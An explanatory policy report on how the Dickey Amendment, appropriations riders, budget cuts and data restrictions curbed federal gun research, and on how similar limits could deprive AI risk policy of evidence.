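# How political limits on research funding could starve AI risk policy of evidence

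## What counts as evidence for policy, and who can cut it off?

Political limits on research funding are the rules, budget cuts and administrative decisions that elected officials and their appointees use to keep public money away from a subject. The best-known American case concerns guns. In 1996 Congress cut a small budget line and added a clause to a spending bill, now called the Dickey Amendment, that bars the use of federal injury prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". According to *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (2022), from the nonprofit research organization RAND, almost no federal money was available for gun policy research for nearly a quarter of a century afterward, "for political reasons". Research on the harms of artificial intelligence is newer, but it depends in part on the same annual spending bills, and the government's own AI testing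 center came under new limits in 2026. Lawmakers might end up deciding about AI as they long decided about guns, without the studies they need, because someone with power over the money preferred it that way.

### What an evidence base contains

An evidence base is the studies and data that policymakers can draw on for a question, and it can be small or large. RAND (2026) reported when it closed its project on the effects of American gun laws that its review had drawn on 67 studies in the first edition and 207 in the last.

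In 2019 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, gave agencies a scheme that divides evidence into four components: foundational fact finding, policy analysis, program evaluation, and performance measurement (tracking a program against its goals). *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (Young, 2021), a memo from OMB's acting director at the time, pairs each component with a question. For program evaluation, the question is how far a program causes the intended outcome, for whom and under what conditions.

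That scheme suits an agency with a program already running. The steps that public health researchers follow are a better guide for a danger that government has not yet decided how to handle. *About The Public Health Approach to Violence Prevention*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, lists these steps: measure the problem, find what raises or lowers the risk, test ways of preventing it, then spread the ones that work. A legislature facing a new harm needs much the same knowledge about how large the harm is, what causes it, and which measures reduce it.

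Gun deaths are easy to count because death certificates record them. Gramlich (2026), in *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.*, gives the CDC's count for 2024 as 44,447 deaths, of which 27,593 were suicides and 15,364 were homicides. Suicides get less public attention, so a legislator who relied on the news would misjudge how most of these deaths occur. Even with good records, some counts depend on definitions. Deaths in mass shootings in 2024 came to 23 if only the FBI's "active shooter incidents" are included, but 510 under the Gun Violence Archive's definition, which includes every incident in which four or more people were shot. A comparable figure for AI would be the number of people who lose money each year to a caller with a cloned voice, but nothing like a death certificate exists for that fraud. Victims choose whether to report it, and many cannot tell that the voice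 was synthetic.

Causes are harder to establish. The CDC warns that risk factors do not themselves cause violence, and showing that one does takes a study designed to test it. *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* followed 26.3 million adults who had not previously acquired a handgun, for up to twelve years, and compared suicide risk between those who became owners and those who did not. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* (Purtle, Mauri and colleagues, 2025) reports the study's hazard ratios for firearm suicide as 7.82 for men and 35.15 for women. Roughly, this means that at any given time male owners died by firearm suicide at about eight times the rate of comparable men without a handgun, and female owners at about 35 times the rate of comparable women without one.

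Researchers also found in the same California data that women living with someone who became a handgun owner had about a 50% higher risk of suicide, and that the increase came from firearm suicides. Because these women had not bought the guns themselves, the result weakens the objection that people who already mean to kill themselves buy guns to do it, though households with guns may still differ from others in ways the data miss. For AI, a comparable question is whether a chatbot gives a novice real help with dangerous laboratory work. Researchers cannot answer it from a file of alarming transcripts. They would have to give the same tasks to one group with the chatbot and another with only a search engine, and recruit enough people to detect a difference.

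A legislature can know the cause of a harm without knowing what to do about it. Purtle and colleagues find strong evidence that a gun in the home raises suicide risk, but call the evidence on whether gun laws lower suicide rates "more equivocal". States with strict laws also tend to have fewer guns, so a simple comparison between states cannot separate the effect of the laws from that of gun ownership. The review therefore relies on studies that compare rates before and after a law changed. Suicide is also statistically rare, so a study can easily miss a real effect. Child-access prevention laws, which penalize adults who leave guns within a child's reach, are among the better-supported measures. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) describes supportive evidence that they reduce firearm homicides and self-injuries among young people.

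On the AI side, the measure might be a safeguard that makes a chatbot refuse to help with a weapon. The usual check is a model evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. A good evaluation can show that the safeguard withstands a given set of attacks. Finding out whether fewer people are harmed as a result would require the kind of count that is missing for cloned-voice fraud.

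### How federal money reaches a researcher

Six agencies matter most for guns and AI.

- CDC tracks deaths, injuries and disease, and funds research on preventing them.
- The National Institutes of Health (NIH) are the main federal funder of medical research.
- The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, funds studies of crime and policing.
- The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university research across the sciences, including computer science.
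- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards.
- CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, runs model evaluations. It began inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, took the name CAISI in June 2025 and had become CAISSI by November 2026.

Congress acts twice before any of these agencies can spend money. It passes an authorization, a law that sets up an agency or program, and an appropriation, a law that lets it commit money. Congress can authorize an activity without being obliged to fund it, as Saturno (2023) explains in *Limitations in Appropriations Measures*, written for Congress's research service. Twelve regular appropriations bills are due each year by October 1. One covers CDC and NIH. Another covers the Commerce and Justice Departments and NSF, so a single subcommittee in each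 chamber handles funding for most of the agencies listed above, including CAISI.

Spending bills are not supposed to make policy. House and Senate rules have separated the two since the mid-1800s, but they allow "limitations", which restrict what an agency may do with the money. A limitation is the classic form of a rider, a condition attached to a spending bill. Whether one is allowed depends almost entirely on its wording. During debate on a fortifications bill for fiscal 1910, the chair ruled out of order an amendment requiring that all material bought under the provision be American-made. The amendment was in order once it was reworded to say that no money could be spent on anything except American goods. A limitation may forbid or cap a use of money, but it may not give officials new duties or alter their discretion under other laws. These restraints apply only when a member objects,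 and for at least two decades the House has debated most spending bills under special rules that waive most such objections. A provision that breaks the rules but passes anyway has the full force of law.

Courts presume that an appropriations act changes substantive law only for its own fiscal year, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts* explains, so Congress has to repeat a rider to keep it in force. It has repeated the Dickey Amendment since 1996. The yearly cycle may even protect such a rider, since copying last year's text is easy and anyone who wants it gone has to fight to remove it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* notes that the executive branch sometimes treats a rider as not controlling, on the ground that Congress has exceeded its legislative power.

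Committees also give agencies instructions that are not law. A written report usually accompanies each spending bill. *Appropriations Report Language* (Aherne, 2023) explains that this report does not bind an agency as a statute would, because it does not go through the constitutional steps that make a statute, but that Congress still expects agencies to comply. Agencies have good reason to do so, since they must ask the same committee for money the next year. The subcommittee drafts the report, takes requests from members and outside groups, and sometimes moves a clause that a member wanted in the bill into the report instead. Nobody can amend the report directly on the floor. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* for fiscal 2027 requires an agency to consult the committee at least four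 weeks before announcing any action related to a program directive in the statement.

A 2018 law, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, requires the large departments to publish plans for building evidence. Under OMB's *Evaluation and Evidence-Building Activities* (2025), a department proposes three to five priority questions, names the administration or agency-head priority that each one serves, and needs OMB's approval before it publishes. Work on each question must finish within twelve months. This limit poorly suits research like the California handgun study, although a department may list one part of a larger question. OMB's 2019 guidance distinguished these plans from research and development planning, so ordinary NIH and NSF grants presumably fall outside them.

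Those grants go through peer review. The agency announces a competition, researchers apply, panels of outside scientists rate the applications, and agency officials make the awards. An August 2025 executive order added a check by telling agencies to designate a "senior appointee" to oversee grantmaking. The White House presented the order as a way to improve the process and end waste. Seger (2025), writing for a federation of scientific societies in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, called the order an attempt to subvert peer review.

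### Five points of control

Someone who wants to keep evidence from being produced or released can restrict research topics, cut budgets, deny grants, withhold data, or block publication.

Topic rules are the most visible limits on research funding. Congress makes them through riders and report language, the White House through executive orders and OMB's approval of priority questions, and agency heads by choosing which competitions to open. A rider is at least part of a public law, so opponents can quote it and try to repeal it.

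Congress first sets budgets in response to the president's request. But an appropriation often covers a broad area and lets the agency head decide how to divide it, so a subject without its own budget line can lose its funding without Congress voting on it.

Agency heads and the officials under them, now including the senior appointees, decide which grants to fund. They can block a single project at one university. A political refusal is also hard to detect, because agencies turn down most applications for ordinary reasons.

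Researchers who have funding still need access to records. *Handgun purchasing characteristics and firearm suicide risk* (Schleimer, Kagawa and Laqueur, 2021) linked death records to the California Department of Justice's file of every legal handgun transaction in the state from 1996 to 2015. If the state had closed that file, the study would have ended even though it still had funding. In AI, the data more often belongs to companies. Developers hold the logs of what people ask their systems, the internal reports of what went wrong, and the models they have not released. Unless a legislature compels disclosure, they can therefore restrict AI research in a way that gun makers never could restrict research into gun deaths.

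Publication control is the power to decide whether finished findings are released, which is separate from the power to fund the work. Agency heads and companies have it over their own staff's work, and funders have it over outside work if the contract says so. Under the 2025 rules, OMB's clearance applies to plans, and evaluators are directed to publish their results once complete. A suppressed finding may be the hardest loss to notice, because outsiders can't tell it is missing unless they know the study existed.

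### Politicization and priority setting

Politicization means choosing what to study, fund or publish based on partisan or interest group aims instead of scientific merit or public need. It can come from any side. A legislator politicizes research by blocking gun studies for fear that the results will support gun control, and so does an official who funds only studies likely to support it. So does an AI company that lobbies to stop research on its products' harms, or an advocacy group that presses an agency to bury a finding of low risk.

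Elected officials are still entitled to decide what public money buys. A Congress that would rather fund cancer research than gun research, or roads than either, has done nothing improper, nor has an administration that wants its departments to study its own priorities. Rasouli's *House Subcommittee Holds First Gun Injury Prevention Hearing in Over 20 Years*, written for the Association of American Medical Colleges, which was itself one of the groups asking for the money, describes a March 2019 dispute over how far politicians should direct research. Democrats, who favored gun research, argued for political direction in the form of a dedicated appropriation. Republicans had been more hostile to the research, but they argued for scientific independence. They worried about directing science agencies toward particular subjects, and Andy Harris of Maryland said that the experts at CDC and NIH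 should decide. Both positions are reasonable, but either could be used to hide other motives.

A fair test is whether the officials would have made the same decision if they had expected the opposite findings. Nobody can run that test directly, so the evidence is circumstantial. A cut to a single topic soon after an unwelcome result looks much worse than a cut across a whole agency with the reasons given.

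The text of a rule may not show whether it will cut off research, either. A ban on spending research money on advocacy is easy to defend, and at the 2019 hearing both Harris and Tom Cole, the subcommittee's senior Republican, described the Dickey Amendment as a guard rail. Rosa DeLauro, the Democratic chair, agreed that the amendment had never banned research but said it had severely discouraged it.

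## How did Congress curb federal gun research without banning it?

The Dickey Amendment grew out of a dispute over a small research program. CDC had funded studies of gun injuries since 1985, and by the early 1990s its National Center for Injury Prevention and Control (the injury center) ran the program. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the leading American gun-rights lobby, regarded the studies as propaganda. The best known of them was published in October 1993.

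### The 1993 study of guns in the home

In *Gun ownership as a risk factor for homicide in the home*, Kellermann, Rivara and colleagues (1993) asked whether keeping a gun at home protects the people who live there or puts them at greater risk. They had no practical way to follow a large group of households for years and count the killings, so they ran a case-control study, which compares people who have already suffered an outcome with similar people who have not. Researchers had used this design to link smoking to lung cancer.

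The cases came from three metropolitan counties in Ohio, Tennessee and Washington State. Of 1,860 homicides there during the study period, 444 took place in the victim's home. For each one, the team interviewed a proxy who could answer for the victim and found a neighbor of the same sex, race and age range as a control. That produced 388 matched pairs.

Proxies reported a gun in 45.4% of the victims' homes and 35.8% of the controls' homes. The odds of having a gun were about 1.6 times as high for the victims' households. But victims also more often rented or lived alone, and their households more often included someone who used illegal drugs, had an arrest record or had been hurt in a fight at home. Adjusting for these differences raised the odds ratio to 2.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.4. The ratio probably rose because renters and people living alone own fewer guns, which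 had hidden part of the difference. Since homicide at home is rare, a person in a home with a gun was roughly 2.7 times as likely to be killed there as a comparable person in a home without one. Almost all the added risk was of being killed by a relative or intimate acquaintance.

A graduate statistics class at Saint Louis University wrote to the journal to ask how many victims had been killed with a gun kept in the house and how many with one the killer brought. Kellermann and two colleagues replied that 93% of the gun homicides had happened in homes where someone kept a gun. Kellermann later corrected the figure to 62%, but even the corrected figure doesn't show which gun fired the shot. GunCite's *Gun Ownership as a Risk Factor for Homicide in the Home*, a critique on a gun-rights website, uses the study's archived data to estimate that the household's own gun was used in at most 34% of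 the gun homicides among the matched cases.

Critics have made mistakes on the same point. In *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*, testimony to the House subcommittee that funds CDC, Lott (2019) said the household's gun was used in only 8 of the 444 killings. The number appears to come from the authors' reply, which said the police had noted that the gun came from the home in 8 of a group of just 14 gun homicides.

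A deeper problem is that people may buy guns because they are already in danger. Lott compares the study to concluding that hospitals kill people because the dead were more likely than their living neighbors to have had a recent hospital stay. The criminologist Gary Kleck similarly objected that the team had adjusted for drug use and arrests but not for drug dealing or gang membership, both of which make a person more likely to own a gun and to be murdered. Kleck (1997), in *Targeting Guns*, also objected that three urban counties with many homicides do not represent all American gun owners.

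David Litaker, a physician at the Cleveland Clinic, pointed out that proxies answered for the victims while most controls answered for themselves. If controls hid their guns more often than the proxies hid the victims' guns, the study would overstate the gap between the groups. Kleck calculated that the result would lose statistical significance if 13.1% of controls and 2.7% of cases had falsely denied having a gun. In a separate survey, 12.7% of people with registered handguns denied having a gun at home. Kellermann and his colleagues replied to Litaker that the controls' proxies had reported more guns than the controls themselves did, which, if anything, supports the suspicion that controls hid guns.

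The authors had a better answer for Paul Blackman, who wrote for the NRA and called it a fatal flaw to count only deaths, because most people who defend themselves with a gun kill nobody. They replied that if guns protected households by any means, including scaring intruders away, homes where a murder took place should have had fewer guns than similar homes nearby, but those homes had more. That is a fair reply about homicide, though it leaves out burglaries and assaults that a gun may have prevented.

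Later national studies found weaker associations. *Homicide and Suicide Risks Associated with Firearms in the Home* (Wiebe 2003) compared 1,720 homicide victims with 8,084 controls and found an adjusted odds ratio of 1.41. *National case-control study of homicide offending and gun ownership* (Kleck and Hogan 1999) looked at killers instead of victims and found a ratio of 1.36 between gun owners and others, which Kleck and Hogan judged to be at least partly spurious. These studies support the direction of the 1993 result, but its estimate of 2.7 is probably too high for an ordinary American household.

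The paper, written with CDC money, also advised that "people should be strongly discouraged from keeping guns in their homes".

### The campaign against the injury center

Soon afterward, the NRA began a campaign to rid the injury center of "anti-gun propaganda", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the NRA Suppressed Gun Violence Research* (2017). Kellermann recalled a note from an NRA research coordinator congratulating him on earning his own file at the group's headquarters.

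Congressional critics first tried to eliminate the whole center in 1995, according to Reason's *Public Health Pot Shots*, a 1997 magazine article by the gun-rights lawyer Don Kates and two co-authors. Ten senators, including Majority Leader Bob Dole, wrote that the research served to "promote a campaign to reduce lawful firearms ownership". The center survived, and its opponents then targeted only the gun research.

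Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican who described himself as the NRA's "point man", led the effort in the House. At a hearing in May 1996, he accused the center's director, Mark Rosenberg, of working to make handgun ownership socially unacceptable. In June, the House Appropriations Committee adopted Dickey's amendment, which combined a rider with a $2.6 million cut. The cut was about 0.1% of CDC's budget and equaled what the center had spent on gun research the year before. In July, the full House voted down an attempt to restore the money.

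The final law, from September 1996, kept the rider, which provided that "none of the funds made available for injury prevention and control" at CDC "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019), Congress left CDC's total intact, but the report accompanying the law assigned $2.6 million to the study of traumatic brain injury. A matching cut took all of the gun program's money. The agency as a whole lost nothing, although many accounts say that Congress cut its budget by the amount it had spent on guns. The instruction to fund brain injury research appeared only in the report, so CDC could in principle have ignored it.

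### How a ban on advocacy stopped research

The rider does not mention research or define "advocate", "promote" or "gun control". This vagueness mattered because findings about guns are easily used in politics. A legislator who opposes gun control might think that any study linking guns to deaths promotes it. Breaking a spending restriction means spending money that Congress has not provided for that purpose, and an official who does so willfully risks a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison.

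CDC could have asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to rule in advance on whether the law allowed it to spend money on a particular project. But a favorable ruling would not have protected the agency from the people who wrote its budget. As late as 2015, House Republicans declared in a committee report that the rider was meant to prevent even data collection that could be "used in any manner to result in a future policy" limiting access to guns. Greenberg (2018), in *Spending bill's gun research line*, notes that this went well beyond the rider's text and that the committee returned to the plain wording two years later, although the law had not changed.

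CDC officials told GAO in 2017 that they had limited gun research for budget reasons, and that they had never read the rider as a ban on research or data collection. They said that in 1997 the agency had lost an amount equal to its gun research spending, and that they had learned more cuts could follow if the research went on. Continuing $2.6 million of gun research would have risked the center's budget for all its other work, including work on car crashes, falls and drownings.

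Congress applied the same rider to NIH in the 2012 spending law, but NIH had not had its budget cut as CDC had. NIH told GAO that it did not find the restriction so limiting and still had a broad portfolio on violence, including firearm safety. The comparison is imperfect, because NIH is far larger than CDC and gun research was never as visible a part of its work, but it suggests that the rider alone would have done much less damage.

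CDC kept funding some gun studies for a short while after 1996, but the money fell away after Rosenberg lost his job in 1999. By then, CDC was avoiding the subject without anyone having to force it to. David Hemenway, who directed Harvard's injury research center, told Greenberg that CDC expected to be "hauled before Congress" and threatened with cuts if a study it funded suggested that more guns were bad for public health. As a small sign of this caution, *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* (Betz, Ranney and Wintemute, 2016) noted that CDC's online index listed more than 2,300 topics, including fireworks and nail guns, but had no entry for "gun" or "firearm".

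Researchers also adjusted, because young scientists choosing a subject need to expect funding throughout their careers, and gun research no longer offered that. Betz and colleagues, all emergency physicians, wrote that the lack of money had "dried up the pipeline of scientists entering the field" and left only a handful of experienced investigators. A missing generation of researchers is harder to replace than lost funding, since newcomers learn the work from people already doing it. *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*, a study of mentoring among firearm researchers, therefore asks whether new money alone will enlarge the field.

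People call this chain of events the chilling effect, but it was never total. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (2026) notes that the National Institute of Justice, which the rider did not cover, kept funding criminal justice research on guns. The CDC itself did occasional research on guns. A gun industry group quoted in TheBlaze's *Congress spending deal includes millions for the feds to research gun violence* lists CDC studies of guns and suicide, of lead and noise at shooting ranges, and of shootings in Wilmington, Delaware. Lott argues that the number of papers never fell.

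### The case for the restriction

Supporters of the rider believed they were stopping a federal agency from campaigning with public money. The fullest statement of their case is *Guns and Public Health* (Kates, Schaffer and colleagues, 1994), a law review article by a lawyer, a geneticist and three physicians.

They first pointed out that the policy goal came before most of the studies. In 1979 the US Public Health Service, CDC's parent agency, adopted the goal of reducing the number of handguns in private hands, starting with a 25% reduction by 2000. They argued that an agency that has already chosen its policy will look for evidence in favor of it and neglect the rest. The article quotes the sociologist David Bordua and the epidemiologist David Cowan: "the advocacy seems to have preceded the health related research".

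CDC officials supplied further evidence. *Trust the Science?* (2021), in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom, quotes a remark that a medical journal attributed to Patrick O'Carroll of the CDC in 1989: "We're going to systematically build a case that owning firearms causes deaths." O'Carroll wrote to the journal that July to dispute the quotation. Rosenberg's best-known remark is from 1994. As quoted in *Taxpayer-Funded Advocacy* (2021), from the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, he said that guns needed to be like cigarettes, "dirty, deadly, and banned". The longer quotation in Reason is more ambiguous. In it, Rosenberg wanted to change how people looked at guns, as had happened with cigarettes, and the three adjectives describe what had become of smoking. Still, a gun owner could reasonably conclude from it that the man in charge of the research wanted the same for guns.

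Kates and colleagues also attacked the scholarship. Kleck's surveys suggested that Americans used guns in self-defense more often than criminals used them to commit crimes. Other criminologists, notably Philip Cook, thought his numbers were much too high. Kates and colleagues accepted that Cook might be right, but complained that medical writers on guns mostly left Kleck out, including his 1991 book, which had won the American Society of Criminology's highest award. When those writers did cite the other side, they sometimes reversed its findings. In 1988 Kellermann and his co-authors cited a book by the sociologists James Wright and Peter Rossi to support the idea that restricting handguns could substantially reduce homicide. According to Reason, Wright and Rossi had found no persuasive evidence for that view. Kates and colleagues argued that peer review had not caught such errors because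 the reviewers shared the writers' outlook.

The choice of subjects also looked slanted. Between 1968 and 1992, the number of guns in the United States more than doubled while deaths from gun accidents fell by two-thirds. Kates and his co-authors thought a neutral agency would have investigated why, looking at safety training and the shift from long guns to handguns for home defense. They also complained that Kellermann would not release his full data and that CDC did not require its grantees to release theirs. Kellermann deposited a dataset in a public archive some years later, but Kleck doubted that it was complete.

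Researchers replied that Congress was punishing results it disliked. Frederick Rivara, one of Kellermann's co-authors, called the campaign "the equivalent of book burning", and the editor of the journal that published the 1993 paper called it an attack on the heart of scientific research. David Satcher, CDC's director, defended the scientists' honesty. Rosenberg had written in 1991 that scientific understanding of the role of guns in violence was "rudimentary". That is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to prove a point, although Reason contrasts his statement with a more confident CDC report from 1987. Rosenberg has always said that advocacy was never part of the center's mission.

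The critics were right that some public health writers treated the harm from guns as settled before they had shown it, and the failure to cite Kleck is difficult to defend. But an investigator's opinions do not make a finding false. Congress could have addressed the complaint by requiring CDC grantees to publish their data, putting criminologists on the review panels, or paying for a study of the fall in accidents. Instead, the rider and the matching cut removed the money for careful and careless studies alike, including any that might have come out in gun owners' favor.

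### Trace data and the extension to NIH

In 2003 Congress began to restrict data as well. When police recover a gun, they can ask the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to trace it through the records of manufacturers and dealers. Together, the traces could show which dealers sell many of the guns that turn up in crimes, and how guns move between states. The Tiahrt Amendments, a set of riders, bar ATF from disclosing its trace data, with exceptions for law enforcement and national security. They also forbid ATF to gather dealers' records in one place or require dealers to take inventory, and they require the FBI to destroy identifying information from a background check within 24 hours of approving a sale.

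More funding would not remove this obstacle for researchers, since no grant can buy records that the agency may not release. The restriction is also more durable than the Dickey Amendment, which lapses every year unless Congress repeats it, because the Tiahrt Amendments contain wording that extends them to all future years. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2016) dates such wording for several ATF riders to the 2012 and 2013 spending laws, after gun control groups had called for the riders' repeal.

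The 2012 law also extended the Dickey Amendment from CDC to the whole Department of Health and Human Services, including NIH. NRA-ILA's *Three more wins in Congress for Gun Owners* (2011) explains that the NRA wanted this because NIH had spent nearly $5 million on gun research since 2002. It cites a $2.6 million project on whether adolescents treated for gunshot wounds were more likely than victims of other assaults to have been drinking or carrying a gun. It also cites a project of just under $2 million on gun violence around bars and liquor stores.

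Neither project was about banning guns, and the second might have led only to different zoning for liquor stores. The NRA called such work "junk science" but did not point to a flaw in the method of any study on its list. It objected instead to a conclusion, saying that the research spread the "false notion" that legal gun ownership endangers public health. The scholars of the 1990s had at least argued about samples and citations.

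### From the 2013 memorandum to the 2020 budget

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following month President Obama sent the department a memorandum directing CDC and its sister agencies to conduct or fund research into the causes of gun violence and ways to prevent it, within the law and "subject to the availability of appropriations". The memorandum settled how the executive branch read the rider, but it could not fund the research. Obama asked Congress for $10 million for CDC, and Congress refused. Congressional Digest reports that the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 19 in June 2015 against removing the restriction. The next year both chambers' committees left a requested $10 million out of their bills for 2017 and kept the rider.

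NIH and CDC responded differently, much as they had to the rider. NIH used the word "firearm" in a funding announcement for the first time in 2013, and by early 2016 it had funded three studies explicitly about gun injuries. CDC commissioned a report on which questions researchers should ask but did not restart its own program.

By then Dickey had changed his mind. He had left Congress and become friends with Rosenberg, and in 2015 they wrote together that federal funding for research on preventing gun violence should increase dramatically. Rosenberg, quoted in Lockwood (2018), *Arkansan ushered in guns-research curbs, came to regret 1990s push*, said Dickey was moved by seeing what was happening to people in schools, in nightclubs and at concerts. Dickey, who died in 2017, compared gun research to road safety research, which had made driving safer without getting rid of cars.

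Dickey and Rosenberg wanted to keep the rider. They thought it could reassure gun owners that CDC would not spend research money on campaigning, and Rosenberg later added that it gave nervous members of Congress political cover to vote for the research. Many medical groups disagreed and asked Congress to drop it. But the practical obstacle, as both men recognized, was a lack of money. CDC already had legal permission to do the research, and repealing the rider would not have funded it.

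In 2018, after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the health secretary, Alex Azar, told Congress that the Dickey Amendment did not impede his department's research. Lawmakers then noted, in the statement accompanying the March spending law, his view that CDC has "the authority to conduct research on the causes of gun violence". One sponsor said that this effectively repealed the amendment. But the statement came with no money, and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Gun violence research funding blocked* reports that experts said little had changed.

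Congress funded gun research again at the end of 2019, after Democrats had won the House. The House passed a bill with $25 million for gun research at CDC and another $25 million for NIH, whose portion did not mention guns by name. The compromise with the Senate provided $25 million in all, split evenly between the two agencies, according to KFF Health News' *Congress To Fund Gun Violence Research For The First Time Since 1990s* (2019). The rider stayed in the law and was by then broader than when federal gun research collapsed, applying to all "funds made available in this title", which covers the whole department.

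### Federal money since 2025

The appropriation has not grown since. In April 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services laid off much of the injury center's staff, and the Justice Department canceled hundreds of grants, including some for research on violence. Neither step needed a vote in Congress. Even when the center gets an appropriation, it may struggle to use it without the people who write funding calls and supervise grants.

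House Republicans tried to end the appropriation itself. *House Republicans defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2025), by the gun-control group Giffords, criticizes the House committee's 2026 bill for giving no money to firearm research or to the national system that collects details of violent deaths. The Senate committee's bill, which had support from both parties, kept funding at the previous level, according to Giffords' *Senate Appropriators protect critical funding for gun violence prevention research* (2025). The enacted law followed the Senate and provided $12.5 million each for CDC and NIH. The $25 million total was the same as in 2020 and worth a good deal less after inflation.

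The dispute resumed in 2026. In May, AAMC, the medical colleges' association, and some 400 other organizations asked for $35 million for CDC, $25 million for NIH and $1 million for the National Institute of Justice for gun research in fiscal 2027. In June, the House committee approved a bill that would again end all $25 million in existing funding, according to Giffords' *House Republicans advance bill to defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2026).

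Researchers with multiyear awards usually receive the money a year at a time, so an agency can also stall a project by delaying a renewal. In its explanatory statement for the same year, the Senate Appropriations Committee directed agencies to make these renewals on time. It also told them to send it a monthly list of every grant whose scheduled renewal was more than 14 days late, with an explanation for each delay.

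## How much evidence was lost, and how is that measured?

Congress took $2.6 million a year away from gun research at CDC, but nobody can list the studies that would otherwise have been done. Researchers have estimated the loss by comparing gun research with research on other causes of death, with its own earlier growth, and with what happened after the money returned. Their estimates differ widely, mostly because each comparison rests on a different assumption about what would have happened without the Dickey Amendment.

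### Gun research and other causes of death

The most widely quoted estimate comes from a short research letter in a medical journal, Stark and Shah (2017), *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence*. Stark and Shah took 30 leading causes of death in the United States from 2004 to 2014. For each one, they added up federal research funding and counted the papers in MEDLINE, an index of medical journals, through 2015. They used these totals to estimate how much money and how many papers a cause of death usually receives, given how many people it kills.

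They used a regression, which fits a line through the 30 causes. Heart disease kills hundreds of times as many Americans as hernias do, so they put both quantities on logarithmic scales:

log(funding) = a + b × log(death rate)

The slope, b, measures how steeply funding rises with deaths. A second regression predicts the number of papers instead of funding. Its predictions for guns and car crashes imply a slope of about 0.65, so a cause that kills twice as many people usually has about 1.6 times as many papers.

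A residual is the distance between a cause's actual figure and the line. Subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing, so here a residual is really a ratio. The line predicted $1.4 billion for gun violence and the actual figure was $22 million, or 1.6% of the prediction, which is a residual of about −1.8 in base-10 logarithms. For papers, the line predicted 38,897 and the actual number was 1,738, or 4.5%. Stark and Shah then divided each residual by its estimated standard error, to show how unusual it was given the ordinary scatter around the line. By that measure, gun violence was the least researched of the 30 causes and the second-least funded. (Nobody could draw such a line for AI, since no comparable count of its harms exists.)

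The study doesn't establish that the rider caused the missing $1.4 billion. It is cross-sectional and pools the years after 1996, so it can't show whether gun research was any closer to the line beforehand. It may well not have been. Stark and Shah remark that injury research in general has lacked support, and they cite a 1986 article, "Death and injury by firearms: who cares?", which appeared ten years before the rider.

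Only falls received less funding than guns relative to their death rate, and Congress never restricted research on falls. Car crashes also received less than the nearly $1.6 billion that the line predicted for them. Part of the shortfall for guns therefore looks like a general neglect of injuries. But that can't explain all of it, because car crashes killed only slightly more people than guns and had 44,710 papers, about 26 times as many as guns and slightly more than predicted.

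The small size of the CDC program is another reason not to blame the rider for the whole gap. If Congress had kept funding at $2.6 million a year, the program would have spent about $31 million over the twelve years of funding that Stark and Shah counted. Even with that added to the $22 million, gun research would have received less than 4% of the predicted amount. To close the gap, the program would have had to grow to about 45 times its size. It might have grown a lot, but few federal programs grow that much.

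The count of 1,738 papers is probably too low, because MEDLINE covers medicine much better than criminology or economics, where much of the work on gun laws appears. Critics also objected to the letter's comparison of guns with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Death certificates put sepsis deaths at about 391,000 over eleven years, but another CDC study estimated between 168,000 and 381,000 in a single year. Stark told The Trace that if he rewrote the letter, he might emphasize car crashes, whose numbers nobody contests. Correcting the sepsis figure would move only one of the 30 points, and guns would still be far from the fitted line.

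Even the amount actually spent is uncertain. Stark and Shah's $22 million works out to about $1.8 million a year, while The Trace (2024) puts average annual spending from 2005 to 2015 at less than $500,000. The two figures presumably cover different sets of projects, but both are far below the prediction.

### Publication trends before and after 1996

*Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* (Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues, 2013) compared the number of papers on firearms and young people with research on other leading causes of death, before and after the 1996 rider. Research on the other causes stands in for how gun research would have grown without the rider, so the general growth of medical publishing should cancel out. According to Stark and Shah, the study found that the number of papers on gun violence rose between 1991 and 2010, but by less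 than expected.

The best-known before-and-after figure, a 64% drop, comes from a study by Ted Alcorn, who worked for Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun-control group that also supported the research. In an interview about the study, *Research Into Gun Violence Plunged Over 15 Year Period* (2016), Alcorn said that the share of scientific research devoted to gun violence fell by 64% in the fifteen years after the mid-1990s. Everytown for Gun Safety's *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016) reported this as a 64% decrease in articles, which is a much stronger claim. The annual number of gun papers in Alcorn's data rose until 1999 and then stayed roughly level through 2012, while the rest of science grew. Gun-control groups cite the study against Lott, but it is compatible with his statement to Congress that the number of papers never fell.

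Papers that acknowledged funding from federal health agencies even became more common. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* lists 38 from 1985 to 1996 (about three a year) and 145 from 1997 to 2013 (between eight and nine a year). Authors may have become more careful about naming their funders, and the rider did not apply to NIH until the 2012 spending law. Still, the figures don't fit the common claim that federally funded gun research stopped.

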